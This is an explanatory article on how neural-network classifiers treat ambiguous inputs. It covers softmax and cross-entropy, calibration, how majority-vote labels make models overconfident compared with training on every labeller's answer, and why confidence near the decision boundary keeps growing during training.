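# What classifiers do with ambiguous inputs: forced labels, confident answers and the definition of categories

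## What makes an input ambiguous, and what must a fixed-label classifier do with it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories from a fixed list. The input may be a photograph, a medical scan or a sentence, and the list may hold two categories, such as "cat" and "dog", or a thousand. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which learn to sort from examples that people have labelled. Such a network assigns a category to every input, even an ambiguous one. An input is ambiguous when more than one label has real support among competent, careful labellers.

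### From a picture to an answer

Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* gives the usual geometric account of how a network classifies pictures. The network receives a grey image of 50 by 50 pixels as a list of 2,500 numbers, which is a point in a 2,500-dimensional space. Photographs of cats fill one complicated region of that space, and photographs of coffee cups fill another. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step until a boundary between the regions roughly fits the labelled examples.

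For each new picture the network computes one raw score per category, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total:

probability of cat = exp(cat logit) / (exp(cat logit) + exp(dog logit))

Suppose a picture yields logits of 2.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total, 10.11, gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The classifier then picks the category with the largest probability, here cat, and reports that probability, 73%, as its confidence.

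The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top category changes. With two categories, these are the inputs whose logits are equal. With more, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows, they are the inputs for which two categories tie and both score higher than all the others. The classifier treats inputs near the boundary like any others, answering "cat" whether the probability of that category is 51% or 99%. The two-category model in the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives an answer even for an exact tie. It has a single output between 0 and 1, and it assigns a value of exactly 0.5 to category 0. The probabilities show how close the decision was, but a user who keeps only the answer loses that information.

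Training also needs a target for each example. A hard label gives all the weight to one category, for example 1 for cat and 0 for dog. A soft label spreads the weight, for example 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which for a hard label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled category. For the picture above, the penalty is 0.31 if the label is "cat" and 1.31 if it is "dog". The penalty is zero only when the labelled category has probability 1, which softmax approaches as the gap between the logits grows without limit. Under the soft label, the penalty is the weighted sum, 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31, or about 0.61, and it is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3.

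Whether these outputs should be read as probabilities depends on the classifier's calibration. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers given at 70% confidence are correct. This is different from accuracy. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* describes a model that is always right but only ever 80% confident, which makes it underconfident. It also describes a model that always gives 25% to each of four equally common categories, which is perfectly calibrated but useless.

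### No output for "neither", "both" or "unclear"

The two outputs of a cat-or-dog classifier sum to one, so the probability of dog is always one minus the probability of cat, and only one of the two numbers can vary independently. That number can lean towards cat or dog or sit in the middle, but no value is left to indicate that a picture shows neither animal, shows both, or is a poor fit for the question of whether it shows a cat or a dog.

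The arithmetic of softmax makes this stricter than it may sound, because only the difference between the logits counts:

| Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| −8 | −9 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −5 | −5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training does not make two high logits mean "both" or two low logits mean "neither", and softmax removes the overall level of the logits anyway.

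*SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising inputs that fit none of a classifier's categories, writes the classifier's output as the probability of each category *given that* the input belongs to one of them. If a cat-or-dog classifier gives a teapot 73% for cat, that means 73% on the assumption that the teapot is a cat or a dog. To drop the assumption, the paper adds a separate score for whether the input belongs to any known category. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) similarly concludes that the training objective has to change if leaving an input unassigned is a possible answer.

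A third category called "neither" would help with teapots if the training examples included enough of them. But the three outputs would still sum to one, so the classifier would still have to split that total between "cat" and "dog" when a photograph shows both animals. Soft labels have the same limit, because 0.5 for each category is the only even-handed label for that photograph and also for one of a blurred animal that could be either.

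### How a picture of a cat can be unclear

A borderline case is an input that lies near the edge of a category, such as a sharp, well-lit photograph of an animal whose mother is a house cat and whose father is a wildcat. People hesitate to call the animal a house cat because of what it is, so a better camera would not help them. Written rules reduce this hesitation but don't end it. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), labellers sorted camera frames by visibility, with rules that distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden", yet every labeller confused these two neighbouring classes. The project's own reference annotator relabelled 232 frames after three months and changed the exact label on 54% of them. Of the frames that got a visibility class both times, 94% received a second label within one class of the first. Some of the apparent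 disagreement between labellers is therefore individual inconsistency near the edge of a category.

A blurred picture is a different problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small photograph from CIFAR-10H, a set of low-resolution images with many human votes on each. The votes on this one are split among cat, dog and bird. A sharper photograph would presumably have settled the matter. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call this "impossibility", meaning that the data do not contain enough information to determine the label. They reserve "ambiguity" for instructions that do not contain enough information. This is narrower than common usage, but the distinction is useful because rewriting the instructions does not help people label a blurred picture.

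Some inputs are ambiguous only because the classifier must give one label when several are correct, as with a photograph of a cat asleep on a keyboard next to a dog. Such images are common in ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes that has been the standard test of image classifiers since 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found more than one valid label on 33.3% of them, and no object from any of the 1,000 classes on 3.8%. They report that the single official label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the picture. The measured share of images with several labels depends partly on how hard people look. Earlier recounts gave between 11.0% and 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to a protocol that at first asked for every visible object.

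Category definitions can also make an input ambiguous, even when the picture is clear and shows an ordinary cat. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes two whose definitions overlap. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as "a cat having a striped coat" and "tabby" as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black". Some dictionaries count stripes as mottling, so a grey cat with black stripes fits both. Other definitions have gaps. A rule for "cat" may leave unclear whether it includes a stuffed toy or a cat visible only in a mirror. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues met such questions so often that they added tags for depictions and reflections midway through the project.

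Finally, labellers bring different histories to the same words. In everyday English, according to Kisel and colleagues, "tiger cat" refers to certain small wild cats of the Americas more often than to a striped pet. Two people can each be careful and consistent and still disagree because they learned different uses of the term. (Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, similarly trace ambiguity to the picture, the labellers' backgrounds and the wording of the task.)

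These causes often occur together in one image. One "tiger cat" photograph shows a grey cat whose coat is barely visible, so the evidence is poor, and the definitions also overlap. The overall frequency of ambiguity is hard to state because it depends on how ambiguity is measured. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) collected at least eleven votes on each object in four datasets and found ties for first place on fewer than 1% of the objects, mostly where classes look alike, objects are small or partly hidden, or image quality is low. Ties are a strict measure, though, because they exclude close votes such as six to five.

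### Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

Some photographs labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. These are mislabelled rather than ambiguous, because no competent labeller would defend the label, especially since "tiger" is a separate class. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues consider a fair estimate of the true share. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the original labels in the whole validation set to be incorrect.

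Still, whether a label is wrong or the input is ambiguous depends on how the class is defined. Another photograph labeled "tiger cat" shows an ocelot, an oncilla or a margay. The label is wrong if the class means a domestic animal, but it would be correct under WordNet's second entry for "tiger cat", a wildcat of Central and South America.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training examples, whether or not people find it hard. If every cat in training had fur, a hairless cat is out of distribution, though most people will easily recognize it as a cat. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. A scan that shows an implant may confuse the network because implants were rare in training, but a doctor can read it, so the system should ask the doctor. An ordinary-looking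 scan may not contain enough information for anyone to decide, in which case the system should report a probability. An image that is not an ultrasound scan has no correct label, and the system should refuse to answer. A detector can be good at catching one of these kinds of input and poor at catching another, so it matters which kinds a test contains.

### Whose probability?

Weiss and colleagues also give a formal definition. An input x is *truly ambiguous* if and only if P(c | x), the probability that x belongs to category c, is greater than zero for more than one category.

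This definition makes ambiguity a property of the classification problem, while a decision boundary belongs to one particular network. Many of the inputs near a network's boundary can therefore be unambiguous. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 test images, out of 10,000, on which a network's probabilities were most evenly spread, and considered only 18 potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were not valid digits, and some were clear digits that this network handled poorly. They made the selection by eye and call it subjective, but even if the true count were several times higher, most of the 300 would still not be ambiguous. The definition also can't be applied to the network's own output probabilities, because softmax never gives exactly zero and every input would count as ambiguous.

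The definition is less helpful on where P comes from. Weiss and colleagues refer to an underlying "ground truth" distribution and to a hypothetical, perfectly trained expert. Nobody can consult such an expert, so in practice researchers count labellers' votes, which don't reliably distinguish a probability of zero from one just above it. If one person in twenty would call a picture a dog, eleven labellers will still all say "cat" about 57% of the time. Conversely, a labeller who picks the wrong label by accident records support for a label that has none. The definition also has no degrees, so a picture at 99.9% cat is as truly ambiguous as one at 50%. It also poorly fits the picture of a cat beside a dog, because both labels are true and probabilities that must sum to one cannot express that.

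This problem stems from an older confusion about what "the probability of cat" means. It can mean the share of labellers who would say "cat", which Tao and colleagues call the annotator distribution, or the chance that the animal really is a cat. Both readings make sense for a blurred photograph, but they can give different numbers. For example, 60% of people might say "cat" when 90% of similar blurs from that camera have turned out to be cats. Even unanimous labellers can be wrong about what a photograph shows. Volkov and colleagues corrected an image labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can barely tell from the American sidewinder, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. For the half-wild cat in good light, once its parentage is known, there is no further hidden fact that would settle the label. The label then depends on how people use the word "cat",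 so the only probability available is the share of labellers who would choose it.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers who study language classifiers interpret the same output both as the chance that the answer is right and as the spread of human opinion. Standard explanations of calibration don't distinguish between these interpretations. According to one, an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but the "event" could be either a correct answer or a person choosing that label.

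If each of 100 photographs would split labellers 70 to 30 in favour of "cat", a network that outputs 70% for "cat" on every one describes the labellers perfectly. But networks are usually scored against majority-vote labels, which keep only the most frequent answer. All 100 labels are then "cat", so the network is right every time at 70% confidence and counts as badly underconfident. Raising its outputs towards 100% would improve the calibration score but make them a less accurate description of the labellers.

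## What does one hard label per example teach about a borderline case?

Developers usually train classifiers on majority-vote labels as well as scoring them against those labels. Suppose 70% of labellers would call a borderline photograph "cat" and 30% would call it "dog". A training set normally holds one hard label for the photograph, either a single labeller's answer or the winner of a vote. The formula for cross-entropy shows why training on these two kinds of label leads to different probabilities.

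### The loss on a 70/30 photograph

Let p be the probability that the network gives to "cat". If the label comes from a labeller picked at random, it is "cat" 70% of the time, at a cost of −ln p, and "dog" 30% of the time, at a cost of −ln(1 − p). The average cost equals the penalty for a 70/30 soft label:

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is therefore lowest at p = 0.7, where its slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero. If the label is instead decided by a majority vote of all labellers, it is always "cat" and the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1.

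| Probability given to "cat" | Average loss, label from a random labeller | Loss, majority-vote label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 2.07 | 0.001 |

The losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An answer of 99% has more than twice the loss of an answer of 70% when scored against the divided labellers, because each "dog" label then incurs a loss of 4.6. When scored against the vote, 99% has almost no loss, while 70%, which accurately describes the labellers, has a loss of 0.36.

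Training changes p by adjusting the logits. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two logits is p minus the share of "cat" labels. With random labellers the slope is p − 0.7, so training widens the gap when p is below 0.7, narrows it when p is above 0.7, and settles at a gap of 0.85. With a voted label the slope is p − 1, which is negative however wide the gap is, so each step widens it a little more. How far this goes in practice depends on the course of training.

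Even the best possible prediction of the divided labellers' answers has a loss of 0.61. A network that matches their split exactly therefore has a higher training loss than an overconfident network trained on votes, and a developer who looked only at training loss would prefer the overconfident one.

### One labeller for each photograph

A single label from a random labeller is noisy but unbiased. If 70% of labellers would say "cat" for each of many similar photographs, each label is 1 or 0, but the labels average about 0.7. With 100 such photographs, the share of "cat" labels is typically within about five percentage points of 70%, and with 10,000 it is typically within half a point. So a developer who can afford only one label per photograph still has the information about disagreement, but it is spread over the whole dataset.

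This averaging works only if the network gives similar photographs similar answers. A large network can instead fit each label separately, with p near 1 for the photographs that happened to get "cat" and near 0 for the rest. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and relabelled 30% of the dogs in the training set as cats. They trained a network until it fitted every label, then tested it on new photographs. It labelled roughly 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats.

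If the network had averaged the labels, it would have given every dog about 30% for "cat" and 70% for "dog", and answered "dog" each time. Instead it answered "cat" for about 30% of the dogs and "dog" for the rest, so a user who looks at one answer cannot see the split. Most of these dogs were presumably ordinary dogs with false labels, so the experiment concerns split labels rather than borderline cases. Still, it shows that a network that memorises its training set may not keep the benefit of unbiased labels and an unbiased loss.

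### What a vote removes

Taking a majority vote changes the average label. For two categories, *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the chance that the majority chooses a label by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half of the labellers choose it. If five labellers each say "cat" with probability 0.7, the chance of exactly three "cat" answers is 0.309, of four 0.360 and of five 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority answer is "cat" 84% of the time. With eleven labellers the figure is 92%, and with 25 it is 98%.

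A network trained on many such photographs would minimise its loss by predicting those percentages. Its best prediction would therefore rise from 70% to 98% as the panel grew from one labeller to 25, even though the labellers remained as divided as before. The percentage rises more slowly when the split is closer. If labellers divide 55 to 45, a vote among 25 of them still comes out as "dog" about 31% of the time. Voted labels therefore preserve some of the doubt only when people are almost evenly split, and the range of splits for which they do so narrows as the panel grows.

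Wei and colleagues assume that each input has one true label, so they count a dissenting vote as an error and the rise from 70% to 84% as an improvement. This fits a blurred photograph of an animal that really is a cat, provided that labellers tend to guess right, but it doesn't fit the half-wild cat. There, the disagreement is the correct information, and voting removes most of it before training starts.

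### More labellers, more overconfidence

Cheng, Asi and Duchi worked out the size of this effect in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, revised October 2026). In their model, an input is a list of numbers, and its score is the sum of those numbers multiplied by fixed weights. Each of m labellers independently answers "cat" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). This probability is 50% at a score of 0, 70% at 0.85 and 95% at 3. All the labellers share the same weights, so they find the same inputs difficult and differ only by chance.

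The task is to recover the weights from labelled examples. Cheng and colleagues use logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum by minimising cross-entropy. They compare fitting it to all m labels for each input with fitting it to a single majority-vote label for each input.

The direction of a model's list of weights sets the decision boundary, and its length, or scale, sets how quickly confidence rises on either side. A model can therefore have the right boundary and still be badly overconfident. Doubling every weight changes no answers, but it raises the confidence for an input at 70% to 84%, and doubling again raises it to 97%.

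Their main results, for inputs that follow a bell curve in every dimension, are these:

| | Training on all labels | Training on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, if the model of the labellers is right | correct | grows as √m |
| Variance of the direction, if the model is right | shrinks as 1/m | shrinks as 1/√m |
| Scale, if the model of the labellers is wrong | does not grow with m | grows as √m |
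| Variance of the direction, if the model is wrong | stops shrinking | shrinks as 1/√m |

The first row shows how each method affects the model's confidence. With one labeller, the two methods are identical and the scale is correct. With more labellers, training on every label keeps the scale correct, but training on only the winning label inflates it. Once the number of labellers, m, is large, quadrupling it roughly doubles the inflated scale. If a project pays for more labels per photograph but publishes only the winning one, models trained on its data will therefore be more overconfident.

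The square root arises because voting narrows the range of uncertain inputs. A vote among m labellers is uncertain only when each labeller's probability of choosing "cat" is within about 1/√m of one half. Quadrupling m halves the width of that range, so the fitted curve has to climb from "dog" to "cat" twice as steeply. The estimated direction improves more slowly because inputs far from the boundary get the same voted label almost every time and provide little information about where the boundary runs, which leaves only a fraction of about 1/√m of the sample informative.

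Cheng and colleagues point out that the vote-trained model is roughly calibrated to the chance that a majority of m labellers picks the right side. Its confidence is therefore sensible as a prediction of the next vote, but too high as an estimate of the share of people who would say "cat".

The problem gets worse when few inputs lie near the boundary, because voting can then produce labels that a linear rule separates perfectly. Logistic regression has no best solution in that case, since larger weights always reduce the loss, just as −ln p keeps falling for the single photograph.

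The original scale is also hard to recover from voted labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that the labels alone do not determine it, because for any other scale and any other number of labellers, some relation between score and individual answers produces exactly the same voted data. Someone who knows the number of labellers and the shape of the true relation can in principle estimate the scale, but the estimate becomes less precise as the number of labellers grows. The information needed for this may no longer exist for the best-known datasets. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were released with one label per image, and according to Cheng and colleagues, ImageNet's creators no longer have the intermediate answers.

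### Tests on birds and small photographs

The model is deliberately simple, and Cheng and colleagues tested its predictions on real labels. Their first dataset has 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels per photograph from paid online workers. They used an existing network to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then compressed these to 25. They fitted both versions of logistic regression to labels from panels of 1 to 35 workers and repeated the procedure 100 times.

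The study measured calibration by comparing the model's probability for an answer with the share of labellers who gave that answer, both on the logit scale. It measured accuracy by counting the individual labels that differed from the model's answer, so even a perfect model could not reach zero error. Both training on all labels and training on the vote gave more accurate models as the panel grew, but training on all labels gave significantly better accuracy and calibration.

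The second test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human answers for each of 10,000 photographs, as ten separate yes-or-no questions such as "cat or not". Labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of the photographs, and on the full set, training on all labels and training on the majority vote gave nearly the same results. The theory predicts this, because taking a vote loses no information when everyone agrees. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 441 photographs with at most 90% agreement, training on all labels again did better. A developer who tests on an ordinary collection of clear photographs could therefore conclude, correctly for that collection, that voting does no harm.

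Both tests fit a linear rule to the outputs of a fixed network, so neither shows what happens when a whole network learns from votes. The calibration measure also uses the labellers' shares as its standard, and training on all labels aims to match those shares. That standard is right for borderline cases, but it partly tests the vote-trained model on a task it was not trained for.

In a third, larger experiment, Cheng and colleagues replaced the human labellers with an 18-layer network that produced random labels for CIFAR-10 photographs from its own probabilities. They could set how reliable these simulated labellers were. They also tested two crowdsourcing methods, Dawid-Skene and GLAD, which estimate each labeller's reliability before combining the answers. Both gave lower error than a plain vote, and lower still when they supplied estimated probabilities instead of a single label. Training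 on all the raw labels gave the lowest error. But the simulated labellers matched the assumed model exactly, so this was the most favourable case for using every label.

### When the vote is the better teacher

Voting does better in the bottom half of the table, where real labellers may not follow the assumed curve. For instance, some may be careful while others click quickly, so the same score means a different probability for each of them. A larger panel then helps training on all labels only until the error in the assumed curve dominates. Training on votes keeps improving, at the slower rate of 1/√m, because a majority only needs to fall on the right side of one half, and it usually does even when the assumed probabilities are wrong.

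Cheng and Duchi (2025) give a more extreme example in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. In their data, some linear rule picks the more probable label for every input, but a linear model may not match the probabilities themselves. For any convex loss of the usual kind, they can construct such data where training on one label per example produces a boundary almost perpendicular to the right one. Training on the labellers' votes recovers the right boundary as the number of labellers grows.

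When labels are divided, the loss cannot reach zero, and a linear model that cannot match every split trades errors on some inputs against errors on others. Once large votes have made nearly every label certain, the correct rule can bring the loss close to zero by growing its weights, the same property of the loss that produces overconfidence. A rule that misclassifies many inputs cannot do this, so voting helps keep the boundary in the right place even though it discards the probabilities.

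It is uncertain how much this matters for neural networks, because the example depends on a model that can draw only straight boundaries. A model that can represent any function, trained with a standard two-category loss and enough data, learns to predict the more probable label even when each example has only one label. Real networks fall between these two models, but are much closer to the flexible one.

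Wei and colleagues report mixed accuracy results. They trained networks on CIFAR-10N, which has three human labels per training photograph and an error rate of about 18%. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 89.77% when they kept the labels separate and 89.52% when they used the vote. They count this in favor of separate labels, but their significance test, which covers three loss functions, gives a p-value of 0.71, so the difference could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10H, where they put the error rate below 10%, the vote did better with 49 labels per photograph, reaching 81.66% against 80.81% for separate labels, and the test supports a difference.

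Wei and colleagues conclude from their theory that keeping labels separate helps most when labellers make many errors or when there are few labellers. Cheng and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about noise. They find that a majority vote loses least when labellers are almost evenly split on most inputs. The two groups define noise differently. Wei and colleagues assume that the error rate depends only on the true class, so a dissenting vote carries no information about the particular photograph. Cheng and colleagues assume that the amount of dissent shows how close the photograph is to the boundary, and only this assumption describes a borderline case.

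Wei and colleagues scored the networks on accuracy against one correct label. A vote-trained network can score best on that measure while giving 98% probability to a category that only 70% of people chose. Voting is therefore reasonable if the user needs only the top category and the labellers are numerous and hard to model. If anyone will read the probability, or act differently on close cases, the individual answers are worth keeping.

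### Photographs made ambiguous on purpose

Most photographs in standard datasets are clear, which makes it difficult to measure how hard labels affect ambiguous ones. For *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) therefore made training sets almost entirely of ambiguous pictures. They started with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and combined photographs either by averaging the pixels of two with random weights or by assembling pieces of four into a patchwork.

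Each new picture has a known soft label, such as 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog for a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog. Xie and colleagues hide this soft label and draw one hard label from it at random, so the blend is labelled "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4. They call the result a quantized label and describe it as a "biased approximation" of the soft label. This is true of any single picture, since a label of 1 is far from 0.6, but over many pictures the draw is unbiased in the sense derived above. Their setting is therefore the case of one random labeller per photograph and does not cover voting.

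They trained an 18-layer network on these pictures and tested it on the original, clear photographs. Ordinary training with cross-entropy did poorly, especially with 100 classes. Their own method, which they call class-wise positive-unlabelled learning, did much better:

| Training pictures | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with the class-wise method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, two photographs blended | 73.83% | 81.80% |
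| 10 classes, four photographs in patches | 63.30% | 72.45% |
| 100 classes, two photographs blended | 35.39% | 51.85% |
| 100 classes, four photographs in patches | 22.86% | 40.25% |

Xie and colleagues' method changes what a label implies about the other categories. Under softmax and cross-entropy, training on the label "dog" for a picture that is half wolf raises the probability of "dog" and necessarily lowers that of "wolf". Their method instead makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each category. A picture labelled "dog" is a positive example for "dog" but an unlabelled one for "wolf", because it may well contain some wolf.

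For each category, the loss has two parts. The first penalises low scores on pictures that carry the label. The second treats every picture without the label as a negative example, then subtracts an estimate of the penalty this puts on pictures that do belong to the category. If the result is negative, it is set to zero. The estimate requires a guess at how common the category is. For blends of two photographs in ten classes, Xie and colleagues set that frequency to 2/10, and they report that moderate changes to it made little difference.

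In the paper's own comparison, most of the gain appears to come from the class-wise treatment of unlabelled categories. The method also uses an unusual measure of the distance between a prediction and its label, which alone gave an average accuracy of 53.83% over the four training sets. Adding the class-wise treatment raised the average to 61.59%, and using that treatment with a more conventional measure gave 60.84%.

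The class-wise method has a smaller advantage over other specialised methods. Several existing techniques for handling wrong labels did slightly better on the two-photograph blends, including ELR, which reached 82.84% with ten classes. The class-wise method led clearly on the patchworks of four photographs, where a single label leaves out the most. All these figures are the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which a developer could not have identified without the test answers.

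Xie and colleagues added a set of images that looks more like real borderline cases. They used an image generator to join halves of animal faces from two of three groups (cats, dogs and wild animals), making 10,207 training pictures, each with one randomly drawn label. On 1,000 ordinary faces, their method's accuracy peaked at 94.28% and averaged 91.01% over the last five passes through the training data. The strongest alternative they list, Co-teaching, trains two networks to select cleaner examples for each other. Its accuracy peaked at 89.12% and averaged 87.21%. The comparison includes no result for ordinary cross-entropy.

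None of the reported comparisons includes a network trained on the true soft labels of the same pictures. The poor accuracy with cross-entropy may therefore come partly from training on blends and testing on clear photographs, and only partly from the single label. Xie and colleagues also state that hard labels on ambiguous data make networks overconfident, but they cite earlier work for this, and their own experiments measured accuracy, not confidence.

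## Why are trained networks so confident close to the boundary?

A network can become overconfident near its decision boundary even when every training label is correct and no majority vote has hidden disagreement. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so even after the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making all the logits larger. This doesn't change the network's answers, but it raises its confidence in them, including for new inputs that lie between the categories.

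### The band around the boundary

Suppose that a single number x describes each picture, negative for dog-like pictures and positive for cat-like ones, and that the network has a single weight w:

probability of cat = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

The boundary lies at x = 0 for every positive w. A picture at x = 0.1 is only slightly more like a cat than a dog, but its probability depends heavily on w:

| w | Probability of cat at x = 0.1 | Width of the 10% to 90% band | Loss on clear examples at x = −1 and x = 1 |
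|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 4.39 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.09 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

The band contains the inputs that get a probability between 10% and 90%. The probability reaches 90% where wx = 2.197, the natural logarithm of 9, and falls to 10% where wx = −2.197, so the band is 4.39/w wide. If w is 50 and pictures are spread evenly from −1 to 1, fewer than 5% of them fall inside the band. A picture roughly halfway between cat and dog therefore gets a confident answer unless it lies within about 0.04 of the boundary.

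The size of w depends on where the training examples lie. With clear cats at 1 and clear dogs at −1, the loss soon becomes almost flat, so w grows slowly. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 brings w to about 9 after 10,000 steps and about 14 after a million. If the examples are at 0.1 and −0.1 instead, w reaches about 46 after 10,000 steps, because only a large weight can give such similar pictures confident and opposite answers. Hard-labelled examples close to the boundary therefore make the band much thinner than clear examples do.

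The same holds for softmax with many categories. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all the logits by a number greater than one leaves the top category unchanged and never lowers its probability. They also found that the size of the logits kept growing as they trained a network on CIFAR-10, both for CIFAR-10 pictures and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

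### What happens after the last training error

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow. Their main theorem covers linear classifiers and makes four assumptions:

- The training data are linearly separable, meaning that some straight boundary puts every example on the right side.
- The loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, and its slope shrinks exponentially, as with cross-entropy.
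- Training uses plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small, fixed multiple of the slope downhill.
- Nothing in the loss penalises large weights.

Under these assumptions, the weights after t steps are approximately ln(t) times a fixed list of numbers, so they grow without limit. That list defines the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. The network's boundary therefore keeps drifting very slowly towards this limit after the last training error disappears. For most datasets, the difference in direction between the weights and the fixed list shrinks as 1/ln(t), while the training loss shrinks as 1/t.

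Logarithmic growth is also slow. Once t is large, weights that reached a given size after t steps need about t² steps in total to reach twice that size. A network's confidence near the boundary has no final value to reach, so in practice it depends on when the developer stopped training.

For networks with several layers, Soudry and colleagues prove the result only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active and inactive units has stopped changing. They also trained an ordinary image network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on its weights, and it behaved much as the theorem predicts:

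| Passes through the training data | Size of the weights | Training error | Error on held-out pictures | Loss on held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

As training went on, the network misclassified fewer held-out pictures, but its loss on those pictures more than doubled because it became increasingly confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to use the held-out error rate, not the held-out loss, to decide when to stop training. This is good advice if users need only the top category, but if they also read the probabilities, it leads developers to keep training while those probabilities get worse.

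### Overconfidence when the data are not separable

Disagreement among labellers often makes the training data impossible to separate. The best weights are then finite, so the weights don't grow without limit. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression is still overconfident in this case.

Like Cheng and colleagues, they assume that the inputs follow a bell curve in each of d dimensions and that each label is a random draw from a logistic model, so the labels are unbiased. They then fit a model of the same form to n examples, with no penalty on large weights. The number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together, with far more examples than dimensions.

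Even so, the model's confidence exceeds the true frequency at every level between 50% and 100%. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as many examples shrink it to about a tenth. It arises because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which make the weight vector too long and point it in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the vector is 10% too long and the cosine of the angle between it and the true vector is 0.95. When the model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, its logit is 2.2. The true logit is on average 2.2 × 0.95 / 1.1, or 1.9, so only about 87% of such inputs carry the label "cat".

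In the proof's formula, the gap is zero at 50% and widest somewhere between 50% and 100%. The theorem therefore predicts that confidence rises too quickly on either side of the boundary. This effect is a milder version of the narrowing band, and more data removes it.

The result does not hold if the number of dimensions stays fixed while the number of examples grows. The classifier is then about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident at any given level. Bai and colleagues also replaced the logistic curve with a specially built one and found slight underconfidence, but only for probabilities between 50% and 51%. They then fitted a linear classifier to 25,000 photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers, from five CIFAR-10 classes. It was overconfident, even though such photographs do not follow a bell curve.

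### Learning the noise item by item

Large networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, which lets them fit even noisy labels. Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with mislabelled dogs illustrated that such a network can fit each label separately instead of averaging over similar photographs. It can use accidental details, such as a shadow or a patch of grass, to separate the photographs labelled "cat" from those labelled "dog".

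Once a network has separated the training photographs by label, its weights can keep growing. It then gives each of those photographs a confident answer that matches its label. It also answers confidently on a new photograph, but that answer depends partly on which accidental details the photograph shares with the training ones.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version of this problem. As in Bai and colleagues, the inputs follow a bell curve and the labels come from a logistic model, but here the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some set of weights reproduces every training label, however noisy the labels are. If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new data grows without limit, and the calibration error never falls below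 a fixed amount.

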